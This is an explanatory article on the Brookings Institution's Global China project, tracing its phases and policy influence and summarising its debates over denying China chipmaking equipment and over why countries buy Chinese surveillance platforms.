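# The Brookings Global China project on Chinese AI, technology standards and surveillance exports

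## What Global China is and whom it reached in Washington

Global China is a research project on China's role in the world. The Foreign Policy program of the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, started it in 2019 and still runs it. It has been called Assessing China since early 2026. Its papers are mainly for US policymakers and cover subjects from China's military base in Djibouti to its influence at the United Nations. Many deal with computer chips, artificial intelligence, the surveillance systems that Chinese firms sell abroad, and the technical standards for such products.

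In spring 2019 Bruce Jones, who directed the Foreign Policy program, interviewed four younger scholars about China. Three of them, Tarun Chhabra, Rush Doshi and Ryan Hass, later edited the project's book with Emilie Kimball, who managed the work. The published interview, *Rethinking US-China Competition* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues, 2019), records broad agreement that the old assumptions of US policy no longer held, but disagreement about what to compare China to. Chhabra thought that an authoritarian China with AI and deep ties to the US economy was in some ways a greater threat than the Soviet Union had ever been. He also thought some decoupling, or deliberate separation of the two economies, was inevitable in sensitive sectors such as telecommunications. Hass worried that bad analogies lead to bad policy, and pointed out that the United States and China were fighting no proxy wars and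 had commercial ties that Washington and Moscow never had. Doshi instead suggested a comparison with the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

Brookings' stated aim was to give policymakers and the public a "new empirical baseline" on China's regional and global ambitions, a common set of facts to argue from. Hass said in Brookings' *What does a global China mean* (2019) that the scholars would assess what China was trying to do and where, what would follow if it succeeded or failed, and how the United States could respond. Most of the people the project asked were not China specialists. An expert on the Middle East or the Pacific Islands would describe how China looked from there. The Ford Foundation helped pay for the project.

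Many of the papers go beyond a "baseline" description and make recommendations. Brookings notes on its publications that each represents only its authors' views, so there is no "Brookings position" on chip exports or on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In *Global China's Growing Role in the World* (2021), a Brookings podcast interview, Hass similarly said that the book's chapters did not all come down on one side and that whether China's strategy would work remained an open question.

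### Four phases and a new name

Most of the project's pages came from its first phase. Reinert, the program's publications editor, counted more than 70 papers and primers by the time that phase ended in late 2020 (*Global China*, a post on his personal site). The last set covered international institutions, and its introduction, Brookings' *Global China*, is typical in tone. It describes China's influence as changing rules on human rights, energy and trade, but says China had not yet achieved what it hoped for with its currency and international law. The book *Global China* (Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues, 2021) came out on 22 June 2021, with chapters grouped under seven headings, including technology. When asked on the podcast what was at the center of the competition, Kimball chose technology and innovation.

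By the time a second phase turned to policy proposals, Chhabra and Doshi had left Brookings. Patricia Kim had joined Hass and Kimball as co-lead by December 2021, when the three convened ten other Brookings scholars for a written exchange on technology. Hass, Kim and colleagues (2021) concluded that continuing existing policy would not protect US interests, but conceded that nobody had settled which technologies were too sensitive to share. The economist David Dollar doubted that Washington could restrict only the sensitive areas and expected it to restrict too much. Melanie Sisson, a defense scholar, argued that because innovations travel quickly, where they arise matters less than what a government does with them, and she thought Beijing had the clearer plan for using them.

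Two policy briefs from the following year are more loosely connected with the project but show the kind of proposals Brookings was then producing. In *A Course Correction in America's China Policy*, Hass, Kim and Bader (2022) accepted that competition was at the core of the relationship but warned against seeing it only as rivalry. Brandt, Kreps and colleagues (2022) did not publish *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* under the project's name, but they thanked Kim and Hass for their suggestions. They proposed a three-month reserve of chips against a supply shock, better federal data on technical talent, and exchanges on AI safety between US-funded laboratories and Chinese researchers. They supported keeping export controls on advanced military technology, but argued that a purely defensive approach would limit US companies' growth.

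In the third phase, which was under way by September 2023, the project leads organized debates in which experts wrote opening statements and then answered one another. The launch text, Brookings' *Global China Project*, called on US leaders to examine the trade-offs and "second-order effects" of their choices. In *Is US security dependent on limiting China's economic growth*, Kerry, Lovely and colleagues debated how far to restrict trade. Daniels, Hanson and colleagues debated Taiwan policy in *Should the United States change its policies toward Taiwan*. In *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China*, Weiss, Jo and colleagues returned to a question that had divided the scholars in 2019. It was also the subject of a live debate, which Brookings (2023) described as a platform for "opposing points of view."

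The fourth phase began as the second Trump administration took office in 2025, and it keeps the same format. Brookings promised assessments of where US and Chinese interests conflict and align. One exchange, in January 2026, was about whether Washington should let Chinese companies invest in US clean energy at a time when AI was driving up demand for power. A month later, in *Redrawing global boundaries*, Galston, Hass and colleagues disagreed with one another about President Trump's claim to primacy in the Western Hemisphere. Most of the seven contributors thought the claim weakened the United States against China or did more harm than good, but Miles Yu thought it strengthened the US position. The project also runs a series called "Lost in translation," on Chinese strategic concepts and what they imply for US policy. Brookings listed new work as late as 17 November 2026.

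Brookings' newsletter still used the name "Global China" on 2 February 2026, in *One year of Trump's China strategy, the PLA's latest purge, and more* (2026). The next issue, *America's narrative on Taiwan, a spheres of influence approach, and more* (2026), used "Assessing China" on 2 March. The change probably came by 18 February, the date of the exchange on the Western Hemisphere, which carries the new name. Brookings did not explain the change in the newsletter. The project went on as before. On the renamed project page, *Assessing China*, Brookings still promised the work of "Global China Phase 4."

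### The technology papers of April 2020

The set that matters most for AI and chips belongs to the first phase. According to its introduction, Brookings' *Global China*, the twelve papers covered:

- the overall US-China technology race (Michael Brown, Eric Chewning and Pavneet Singh)
- regulation of large US technology firms (Tom Wheeler)
- AI-enabled and autonomous weapons (Elsa Kania)
- 5G mobile networks (Nicol Turner Lee)
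- digital payments (Aaron Klein)
- surveillance systems (Sheena Chestnut Greitens)
- the competition for technical talent (Remco Zwetsloot)
- technology transfer and alliances (Andrew Imbrie and Ryan Fedasiuk)
- biotechnology (Scott Moore)
- outer space (Frank Rose)
- the security of power grids (Tom Stefanick)
- semiconductors (Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn)

Brookings' partner was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET described the whole set of papers as a collaboration between the two institutions and did not identify particular papers as joint. Its program for the launch webinar lists Flynn, who co-wrote the paper on chips, and Imbrie, who co-wrote the one on technology transfer, as affiliated with CSET. Chhabra, who moderated a panel, belonged to both institutions.

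The introduction also described a disagreement about China's record. Some analysts stressed the gap between the targets in Beijing's five-year plans and what China had achieved, while others saw extraordinary progress over the same decades. This disagreement matters for policy because a government that expects China to fall short on its own has less reason to try to hold it back.

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or know-how abroad, or allows it only under license. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, or sets what a product must do. Brandt and colleagues explained that an AI standard can require a system to produce outputs people can understand, or to fail safely.

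Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. Export controls are harder to apply to these models than to hardware, because customs officers can stop a machine at a port but no government can recall a file once people all over the world have copied it.

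### Access and influence

Officials paid attention to the project. Randall Schriver, then assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, gave the keynote when Brookings released a batch of papers on 1 October 2019. He said he had been following some of the earlier papers and found the two-year plan encouraging (Brookings, *Global China*, transcript, 2019). David Stilwell, then assistant secretary of state for East Asia, gave the keynote at the launch of another batch.

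This access is well documented, but Schriver's own speech is a reason to be cautious about inferring influence from it. Six months before the papers on surveillance and 5G came out, he told the audience that China was beginning to export facial recognition software and nationwide surveillance tools to countries that were learning from its way of governing. He also said that the Pentagon was in deep conversation with allies about the risks of new technologies such as 5G. An official who voiced the same worries in 2021 need not have got them from Brookings, and the papers may have reflected official thinking as much as they shaped it.

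Describing how think tanks try to have an effect, Jones said at the same event that scholars in his program were advising the Biden, Warren and Buttigieg presidential campaigns, among others, on their own time, while colleagues on leave worked in the Trump administration. He was talking about the whole Foreign Policy program and did not say which of these people had written for Global China.

The project's contributors and its audience overlapped. Chhabra, Hass and Kimball had all served on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, before they edited the book. Brown, whose paper opened the April 2020 set, appeared at the launch webinar as a speaker from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Schriver returned in October 2025 to contribute to one of the project's exchanges. This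 overlap gives ideas a route into government, but it also makes the effect of any single paper very hard to isolate, since an administration may hire an author for views that person held before writing the paper.

The book's most prominent endorsements are even weaker evidence. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Adam Schiff, who chaired the two congressional intelligence committees in 2021, both praised its recommendations without naming any. Stilwell, who had spoken at a launch, and the president of Brookings also endorsed it. Publishers request such endorsements to sell books, and the endorsements are not reviews. At most, they show that senior members of Congress were willing to support the work publicly.

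Brookings scholars have continued to have access to members of Congress. *Our 2025 Year in Review* (2025) records a public conversation that Hass and Kim held in February 2025 with John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who has taken part in the project's recent exchanges, testified before that committee in April 2026. Both were activities of Brookings' wider China Center or its staff, not of the project. Proof of influence would require other evidence, such as an official document that cites a paper or a rule that adopts a proposal hardly anyone else was making.

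### Three disputes about technology

The April 2020 papers offered Washington two approaches to staying ahead of China. Khan and Flynn wanted the United States and its allies to deny China the machines that make advanced chips. Brown, Chewning and Singh wanted to compete with China rather than contain it, with more money for research, more engineers and more patient investors. The US government has usually done some of both, but the two approaches rest on different guesses about China. Denying China the machines makes sense if it cannot soon build its own, while investing at home makes more sense if cutting China off mainly spurs it to try harder.

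A second dispute is about what drives surveillance exports. Schriver spoke of Beijing exporting tools from its "domestic toolkit," which suggests that the supplier takes the initiative. Greitens also gave weight to the buyers, many of whom face violent crime and want something that works. The remedy depends on which view is closer to the truth. Pressure on Chinese companies will do little for a mayor who still needs a police system, unless someone offers an alternative.

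The phrase "AI race" assumes that both countries have the same goal. Kania's 2020 paper dealt with one area, the Chinese military's work on intelligent weapons. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) addressed Congress on the two countries' separate strategies. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Hass asked him and R. David Edelman why the two countries had taken such different approaches. Chan has also written that Washington and Beijing differ over how much AGI matters. If he is right, the United States could be well ahead on AGI and still be behind in the competition that Beijing cares about.

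## Whether to deny China chipmaking equipment or outcompete it

In 2020 China could make fairly advanced computer chips, but only with foreign machines. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands preserve this dependence by no longer selling China the machines that make advanced chips, while still selling it most of the chips themselves.

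### The argument for denial

Chips run faster and more cheaply as their transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, get smaller. The industry names each generation by a length in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter. In 2020 the leading generation was 5 nm, which only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea were making. Khan and Flynn start from the claim that AI, advanced surveillance and the supercomputers used to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons all require chips at or near that level. "Require" is a bit strong, because by their own account older chips are slower and cost more for the same work, so a government willing to pay could still use them for some of this computing.

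A factory that made leading chips cost more than $10 billion, and few companies could afford to keep up. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, 26 at 45 nm or below, and three at 5 nm. In the launch webinar (transcript in Brookings 2020), Flynn said world demand left room for about three leading factories. A subsidized Chinese factory would therefore push out an existing one, quite possibly the American one. He thought China could catch up within ten years if it could keep buying chipmaking equipment.

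China was already subsidizing its chipmakers heavily. Between 2014 and 2018, state support for SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, equaled over 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. SMIC had just begun making a small number of 14 nm chips, about five years behind the leaders. It had also relied on stolen Taiwanese designs and perhaps a thousand engineers hired away from Taiwan to get that far.

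But SMIC's factories ran on imported machines. Khan and Flynn put equipment at as much as 80% of the cost of building a chip factory, although they also cite an industry estimate of 57%. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the world market for this equipment, and Chinese companies held about 2%. Supply was most concentrated in photolithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold machines that could do this at scale for transistors of 90 nm or less, and only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to mass-produce the smallest transistors.

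If the three governments acted together, China would have to build its own machines, and Khan and Flynn thought it would fail for the foreseeable future. They expected central planners to waste money, and they pointed to the shortage of experienced engineers, the complexity of the machines and the head start of existing companies. Flynn added that ASML's rivals could not enter its market despite strong financial incentives and decades of relevant experience. In a Brookings podcast, *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020), Khan said China would have to retrace work that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that controls would "maybe" spur it to try.

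Much depends on that "maybe." Khan and Flynn cite Beijing's low spending on equipment as a bad sign for China. Of the first $12.7 billion that one state fund had spent by 2017, 65% went to chip factories and only 8% to equipment and materials. But a Chinese chipmaker that could buy from ASML had no reason to buy a worse machine at home, and Beijing had little reason to pay for one. Denying China the equipment changes both incentives, so spending before the controls doesn't reliably predict spending after them.

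The comparison with ASML's rivals is persuasive for EUV but much less so for 45 nm, where Khan and Flynn wanted to draw the line, because the industry had been mass-producing chips at that size since 2007. Khan guessed in the podcast that even if China managed mass production with its own tools within five years, the technology might be decades old. A full set of Chinese 45 nm machines in 2025 would have roughly fitted that description, but it would also have undone much of the effect he and Flynn hoped for.

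### What to forbid and what to sell

The 45 nm line came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen governments on controlling exports with military uses. Member governments already required licenses for lithography machines that could work at 45 nm or below, but they usually granted them, which Flynn said was how China had got down to 14 nm.

Khan and Flynn wanted governments to presume denial instead. Their highest priority was any lithography machine that could make transistors of 45 nm or smaller, which includes EUV machines and the older "immersion" machines that ASML and Nikon both sold. The existing wording left out the more advanced immersion machines, and they wanted to close that gap. They would then extend the presumption to other equipment in which the allies were dominant. Three countries are not enough for some of this equipment, and their preliminary list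 also includes Germany for one type of machine, South Korea for several and Taiwan for others.

Khan and Flynn recommended almost the opposite for finished chips. The allies should keep selling them to China for peaceful commercial purposes but refuse them to the military and the surveillance apparatus. They argued that a ban on chips would give Chinese factories a captive market, and thought chip controls might be inadvisable until the equipment controls had shrunk China's capacity. Khan also said in the podcast that companies such as Intel and Nvidia earned between a quarter and two-thirds of their revenue in China, and that this revenue paid for research. Flynn stressed what he called "option value", meaning that if China had to import its chips, democracies could cut off sales later if they needed to.

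This depends on telling civilian buyers from military ones. When the podcast's host, Lindsey Ford, raised that problem, Khan conceded that there was "no precise solution." He suggested close scrutiny of state buyers and of anyone building supercomputers or large data centers likely to serve the military. Private companies caught helping the military would lose all access to chips from democracies, and he hoped fear of this would keep most of them away from military work. The threat is a plausible deterrent for a company that sells phones abroad, but it looks weak for one whose main customer is the Chinese state.

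### How the forecast works

Khan and Flynn estimated the result. They assumed that all Chinese-owned capacity to make transistors of 45 nm or less would eventually close, and calculated what share of world production China would have left. They also gave figures for all factories in China, assuming the allies would keep supplying the foreign-owned ones.

| Share of world capacity | Before controls | After controls | Relative fall |
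|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned factories | 15.2% | 10.6% | about 30% |
| Chinese-owned factories, quality-adjusted | 3.0% | 0.2% | about 93% |
| All factories in China, foreign-owned ones spared | 22.6% | 18.0% | about 20% |
| All factories in China, foreign-owned ones spared, quality-adjusted | 6.1% | 3.3% | about 46% |

The plain figure counts wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, processed each month. The quality-adjusted figure counts transistors made each month. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit where one did before, so a wafer of advanced chips carries far more of them. If the 45 nm-and-below factories closed, China would lose under a third of its wafer output but nearly all its transistor output. These losses imply that a wafer from a factory that would close carries roughly thirty times as many transistors as a wafer from one that would stay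 open. China would still make plenty of simple chips for cars and appliances, but almost none of the kind that matter for AI.

The calculation assumes that every factory worked entirely at the smallest node it supported, or even at one its owner was still planning. Khan and Flynn acknowledged this and thought SMIC's true 14 nm capacity was probably lower than the data showed, so part of the capacity China "loses" in the forecast did not yet exist. The headline fall to 0.2% covers only Chinese-owned factories. If foreign-owned factories in China keep running, the country as a whole loses a little under half its quality-adjusted share.

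Most importantly, the forecast has no date. It assumes that the machines China already owned would wear out once foreign engineers stopped repairing them. Khan and Flynn cited Fujian Jinhua as a precedent, a Chinese chipmaker that halted production after Washington cut it off in 2018 and American and Dutch equipment companies withdrew their staff. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing the machines in a new $6 billion factory. An established company with its own trained engineers and older machines to strip for parts could probably keep producing for much longer.

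Khan and Flynn also expected equipment companies to lose little or no revenue in the long run. They reasoned that the world would want the same number of chips wherever they were made, so equipment orders would move to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. ASML's chief executive had said much the same about his company's machines in January 2020. This seems right about ordinary demand but not about demand created by subsidies. By late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment, ahead of Taiwan, which had more factory capacity. Khan and Flynn called that a market distortion. Buyers elsewhere would not automatically replace purchases that Beijing had been paying for. Khan and Flynn proposed joint research funding partly to make up for near-term losses.

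### The case for competing instead

In Brookings' *Preparing the United States for the superpower marathon with China*, Brown, Chewning and Singh described a race likely to last several generations, in which the United States should "compete with rather than contain China." They thought the Cold War a poor guide because China's economy is so large and so entangled with everyone else's. They called for research money, engineers, patient investors and an economic strategy coordinated across government. If the race does last generations, a lead gained by withholding machines lasts only until China builds its own, while a better research system keeps producing new leads.

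Singh later expanded on this argument. In the December 2021 exchange that Hass and colleagues convened, he pointed out that US defense research had fallen from 36% of the world's research spending to 3.1%. He argued that the Pentagon could no longer set the direction of technology and that Washington had to work with companies that answered to consumers. In the 2023 debate between Kerry and colleagues, he called for raising federal research spending from less than 1% of GDP to at least 2%. He also proposed combining the grants, loans and purchase commitments now scattered across many agencies, so that the government could support a costly technology from the laboratory to the factory.

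Singh still wanted the government to use export controls, but with more precision. By 2023 he was listing them among the "meaningful defensive interventions" already under way. He disagreed with Khan and Flynn mainly about how much controls could achieve.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, focused instead on competition inside the United States. In *Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home*, Wheeler (2020) accused the large American technology companies of using China as an excuse to avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, for instance, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Wheeler thought China would always have more data, because it has more people and they do more of their daily business through apps. He argued that the United States could win only by inventing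 more, and that new companies could not do that while a few dominant ones kept the data to themselves. He wanted Congress to make the dominant companies share their data while protecting privacy.

His best evidence comes from the chip industry. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license about 8,600 patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Over the next five years patenting rose by 25% in the affected fields compared with similar ones, mostly because of young companies. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, said the settlement let the semiconductor industry get started.

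Wheeler's remedy suits software better than it suits chip factories today, because a start-up with access to data can train a model but cannot build a $10 billion plant. If Flynn was right that the world has room for about three leading factories, some form of national champion is hard to avoid at the leading edge of chipmaking.

Remco Zwetsloot's *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (2020) is probably the paper most directly relevant to whether denial works. Zwetsloot found that about 90% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates at American universities between 2014 and 2018 stayed in the United States. Beijing had been trying hard to bring such people home. Its best-known program had recruited around 7,000 people in ten years against a target of 2,000, but there was no sign that fewer graduates were staying in America. Chinese officials saw graduates staying abroad as a serious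 obstacle. Zwetsloot warned that broad visa restrictions would remove that obstacle, and that if Washington acted alone, many of these people would go to other rich countries.

In the podcast, he said the White House seriously discussed banning all Chinese students in 2018. He said international students had accounted for all the growth since 1990 in graduate enrollment in the fields that feed the American chip industry. He also warned that American companies short of staff would open laboratories abroad, including in China, so restrictions meant to keep technology from leaking might lead to some leaks.

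This fits Khan and Flynn's argument. One of their four reasons for doubting that China could build its own machines was its lack of experienced engineers. Every specialist who stays in California helps maintain that shortage, so a visa policy that drives such people out works against the equipment controls. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in a March 2026 brief. It accepts tighter safeguards in sensitive areas but warns that overly broad restrictions speed up China's drive to build its own capacity beyond American influence.

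The economists and lawyers at Brookings objected more generally to overly broad restrictions. Dollar agreed in 2021 that keeping sensitive technology apart was in the US interest, but he warned that large-scale decoupling would mean less innovation and slower growth in American living standards. Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, wanted restrictions to depend on risk. He wrote that advanced chips mattered strategically but not every chip did, and that not every research partnership created an opportunity for spying. As a Commerce official about a decade earlier, he had himself blocked Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, from testing equipment for American emergency-service networks.

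Khan and Flynn would presumably answer Dollar that lithography machines are about the easiest technology in the world to restrict, because they are enormous, they need constant servicing, and two companies make nearly all the important ones. That is a good argument for machines, but it does not apply to finished chips, which are small and have thousands of harmless uses.

Andrew Imbrie and Ryan Fedasiuk stood between the two camps. According to Brookings's introduction, they studied how technology reaches China through scholarships, start-up competitions and foreign investment. A ban on lithography exports would not close these channels. They recommended that the United States and its allies collect better data on them and coordinate investment screening. Like Khan and Flynn, they thought allies had to act together. But they also wanted governments to work out beforehand whether their companies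 could survive Chinese retaliation and lost sales, a question Khan and Flynn treated briefly.

### The controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration imposed controls that went further than Khan and Flynn had proposed. In the 2023 debate, the economist Mary Lovely said the controls limited the use of American equipment, software and expertise to make advanced chips in China. They also restricted sales of the finished chips needed for AI and supercomputing.

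The equipment controls closely followed the logic of the 2020 paper, but the chip controls did not. Khan and Flynn had wanted to sort buyers by who they were and what they were doing, and to leave finished chips largely alone until Chinese factories had lost the ability to replace them. Washington instead restricted a whole category of chips at the same time as the equipment. Khan had wanted to keep chips away from supercomputers and data centers that might serve the military, and an official who doubts that anyone can check what happens inside a Chinese data center may prefer to restrict the chip itself. The drawback, as the paper warned, is that Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have a strong reason to order Chinese ones.

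In 2020, getting the allies to agree looked like the most fragile part of the plan. By the time of the debate, both the Netherlands and Japan supported the restrictions. Lovely, who opposed trying to weaken China, considered this a success and contrasted it with President Trump's tariffs, which no other country had joined. She thought the allies agreed because the controls were narrowly targeted and had a clear rationale, though she noted complaints that they covered too much, such as certain memory chips.

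Kerry was less sure that the advantage would last. He expected most export controls to lose their force as China built its own capacity and found other suppliers, and he pointed to questions about whether Huawei had produced advanced chips for its phones. A 7 nm phone chip would be consistent with Khan and Flynn's claim that, without EUV machines, Chinese factories could not get beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future. Large numbers of such chips would be evidence against their forecast that China would lose nearly all its advanced capacity. Chips well below 7 nm, or a Chinese EUV machine, would be stronger evidence against them. One year was too short to test the forecast, which depended on old machines wearing out.

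Kerry also thought the administration had undercut itself. The controls were narrow, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had spoken of keeping "as large a lead as possible," and many people took this to mean that the real target was China's growth. That did not worry Liza Tobin, who argued that Beijing would blame Washington for its economic troubles whatever Washington said. She thought the United States should aim to degrade China's military and technological capabilities and counter its coercive trade practices, and accept slower Chinese growth as a side effect. She warned against expecting quick results, since even high estimates put China's military spending below 4% of its GDP and Beijing could protect that spending for years. She also proposed that allies steer their purchases of advanced technology toward one another to replace some of the demand their companies lose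 in China.

None of the four wanted to slow Chinese growth for its own sake, and none called for abandoning the chip controls. Since the 2020 papers, the debate had shifted from whether to deny China technology to how much to deny it and for how long. Tobin and Lovely could both support the October 2022 rules but disagreed about almost everything that might come next.

The timing is a reason to be cautious about crediting Khan and Flynn with those rules, even though Khan later held government posts. Before their Brookings paper came out, the Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China, as the Trump administration had pressed it hard to do. Khan had also already recommended a presumption of denial in a CSET paper of December 2019. The Brookings paper's more distinctive advice was to hold off on restricting finished chips until the equipment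 controls had worked, but Washington did not follow that advice.

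## Why countries buy Chinese surveillance systems, and who sets the standards

Washington could restrict chipmaking equipment because the United States and two allies made nearly all of it. It has much less control over the police systems that Chinese companies sell abroad, so a lot depends on what the buyers want. In the project's paper on the subject, *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, Greitens (2020) tried to establish who was buying these systems and why.

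### Counting the buyers

Greitens, a political scientist, led a team that searched company, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. The team counted a city only if it had adopted a whole platform, not just Chinese cameras. A platform is software that combines camera feeds, criminal records, other government databases and face or license-plate recognition, and sends the results to a police command center. Huawei, the largest supplier, calls its version Safe City. By this test, at least 80 countries adopted a Chinese platform between 2008 and 2019, most of them in the last few years of that period.

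Earlier counts were lower. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, discussed 18 countries in 2018. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute covered 43 in April 2019, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies covered 52 that fall. But Huawei claimed in its 2018 annual report to serve more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions.

These numbers differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The count of 52 countries covers only Huawei's Safe Cities, while Greitens included other suppliers such as ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, found Chinese AI surveillance technology in more than 60 countries, according to The Japan Times (2019). Carnegie found fewer countries than Greitens even though it also counted facial-recognition cameras that were not part of a platform. Her longer period and use of four languages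 probably explain much of the difference. Her total is also cumulative, so it includes any country that later gave up its system.

Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and it declined to give Greitens a list of the 100 countries it claimed. She thought the true figure lay between Huawei's number and the think tanks' counts.

### Crime, strategic ties and regime type

Greitens divided the possible reasons for adoption into push factors on China's side, such as a loan meant to win influence, and pull factors on the buyer's side, such as a high murder rate. She found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to Beijing were both more likely to adopt the platforms. The level of democracy made little difference. France and Germany had such projects, as did Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia.

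Greitens was keeping the statistics behind these findings for a book, so the paper gives no correlation coefficients or regression results. It also does not explain how she measured strategic importance. Readers therefore can't tell whether crime or strategic importance mattered more, or whether the link with crime would remain after adjusting for national income.

In 2025, Greitens testified to a commission that advises Congress on China. Her testimony, *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, reported that the strongest predictor of whether a country adopted Chinese surveillance systems was whether it had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. This finding, from a working paper with Edward Goldring, gives more weight to China's foreign policy than the 2020 paper did. It doesn't settle whether China's promotion of its systems matters more than buyers' demand,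 because some governments may sign a partnership because they want what China sells.

The testimony also distinguishes authoritarian governments, which want help staying in power, from buyers with a "genuine and legitimate desire" to reduce violent crime. China appeals to the second group because its help is available, quick and cheap.

Mayors, governors and local police chiefs often make the first decision to buy. Voters or superiors judge them on crime, jobs and tourism, and sometimes expect results before the next election. A closed system that works as soon as it is installed suits that timetable better than the open systems the US government prefers. Warnings about Chinese grand strategy may mean little to these officials, so Greitens advised US diplomats to adapt their message to each country and talk less about China.

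### Safe Philippines

Chinese promotion and local demand are hard to separate in the case Greitens described at most length. The Philippine police had wanted a large camera network under the previous government but could not afford one, Interior Secretary Eduardo Año said in PTV News' *Safe PH Project to improve police response time, deter crime*. His department submitted a feasibility study in December 2016, and China later offered the money. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the two governments agreed on a system of 12,000 cameras, with a command center linking the police, fire, prison and emergency services. China Eximbank, a state bank, would lend 19.11 billion pesos of the 20.31 billion peso cost, or about 94%. The project aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response time by 25%.

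A Chinese state company won the contract. Huawei's bid had failed to meet the specifications, but Huawei supplied the equipment.

Legislators objected to Huawei's involvement because of hacking and espionage allegations against the company, and they asked whether Chinese law could require it to hand over Philippine data. In a statement published by the Senate of the Philippines, Senator Ralph Recto agreed that Filipinos needed an emergency response system but criticized this one's hasty evaluation and its "tied loan," which requires the borrower to buy from the lender's companies. Inquirer's *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019) reported that in January 2019 the Senate added provisions to its version of the budget to block payment. Año promised that only Filipinos would run the system.

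Greitens wrote that the system was due to be fully working by 2022. But the two sides did not sign the loan until June 2021, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase 1*, an entry in a database of Chinese lending. The loan was for about $276 million, less than the $337 million Manila had requested, because Davao City and Makati had not joined. In May 2022 Interior Undersecretary Epimaco Densing said that the department had given up on the project in late 2021 because the funds had never been released. He still recommended it to the next government, according to the Inquirer's *DILG exec urges next admin to pursue CCTV project for PH* (2022). AidData could not establish whether the loan itself was canceled.

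The 2016 study shows that demand came before Xi's visit, while Recto, a Filipino senator, gave the push explanation when he called the project a "donor-driven expenditure." Densing blamed the funding and said the department had dealt with the security concerns. The Senate's objections may have helped to slow the funding, but Densing doesn't say so in his account. The case also shows that counts based on announcements can be too high, because a signed contract may never be carried out.

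### Is Beijing exporting authoritarian rule?

Many people in Washington put more weight on Beijing's intentions, as Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole did in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, which Brookings published separately in August 2019. In a passage Greitens quotes, they argued that China exports information technology for revenue and data, but also for "greater strategic leverage vis-à-vis the West."

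In *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, a Brookings brief without the Global China label, Peterson and Hoffman (2022) described how Chinese companies design surveillance products around the Communist Party's political needs, including tracking people who petition the government and Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Foreign customers therefore get tools built for coercion, even if they bought them to catch thieves. The supplier may also get data that improves its facial recognition. Peterson and Hoffman noted that Chinese companies had offered equipment in Latin America at a discount or for free, so the companies were pushing adoption whether or not Beijing planned it.

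The best statistical evidence on the buyers comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They started from Carnegie's sources, searched company websites and news reports for more deals, and found 1,636 between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57. Another part of Brookings, its Center on Regulation and Markets, published an earlier version of the paper (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023).

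China's deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and the combined group of autocracies and weak democracies. This split seems to support Greitens, but it doesn't account for autocracies tending to be poorer and buying less advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 other categories of advanced goods, adjusting for each country's GDP and distance from the exporter. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American exports showed no such difference. Accounting for Chinese aid barely changed the result, which is some evidence that Beijing isn't simply paying friendly autocrats to take the technology.

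Greitens counted police platforms, whereas Beraja and colleagues counted any announced surveillance AI deal, including sales to private companies, so their results don't directly contradict hers. Still, they make her finding that regime type hardly matters look too strong as a general statement about Chinese surveillance technology. Their data may miss sales to dictators that American companies kept quiet about, although leaving the United States out of the comparison gave very similar results. They had contract values for only about 5% of deals.

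Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced goods in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. Beijing does not decide when protests break out in other countries, so this suggests that the demand comes from the buyers. Local officials talk about fighting crime, but these governments also seem to want help controlling crowds. Greitens had already written in 2020 that better surveillance could both improve public safety and help repress the opposition.

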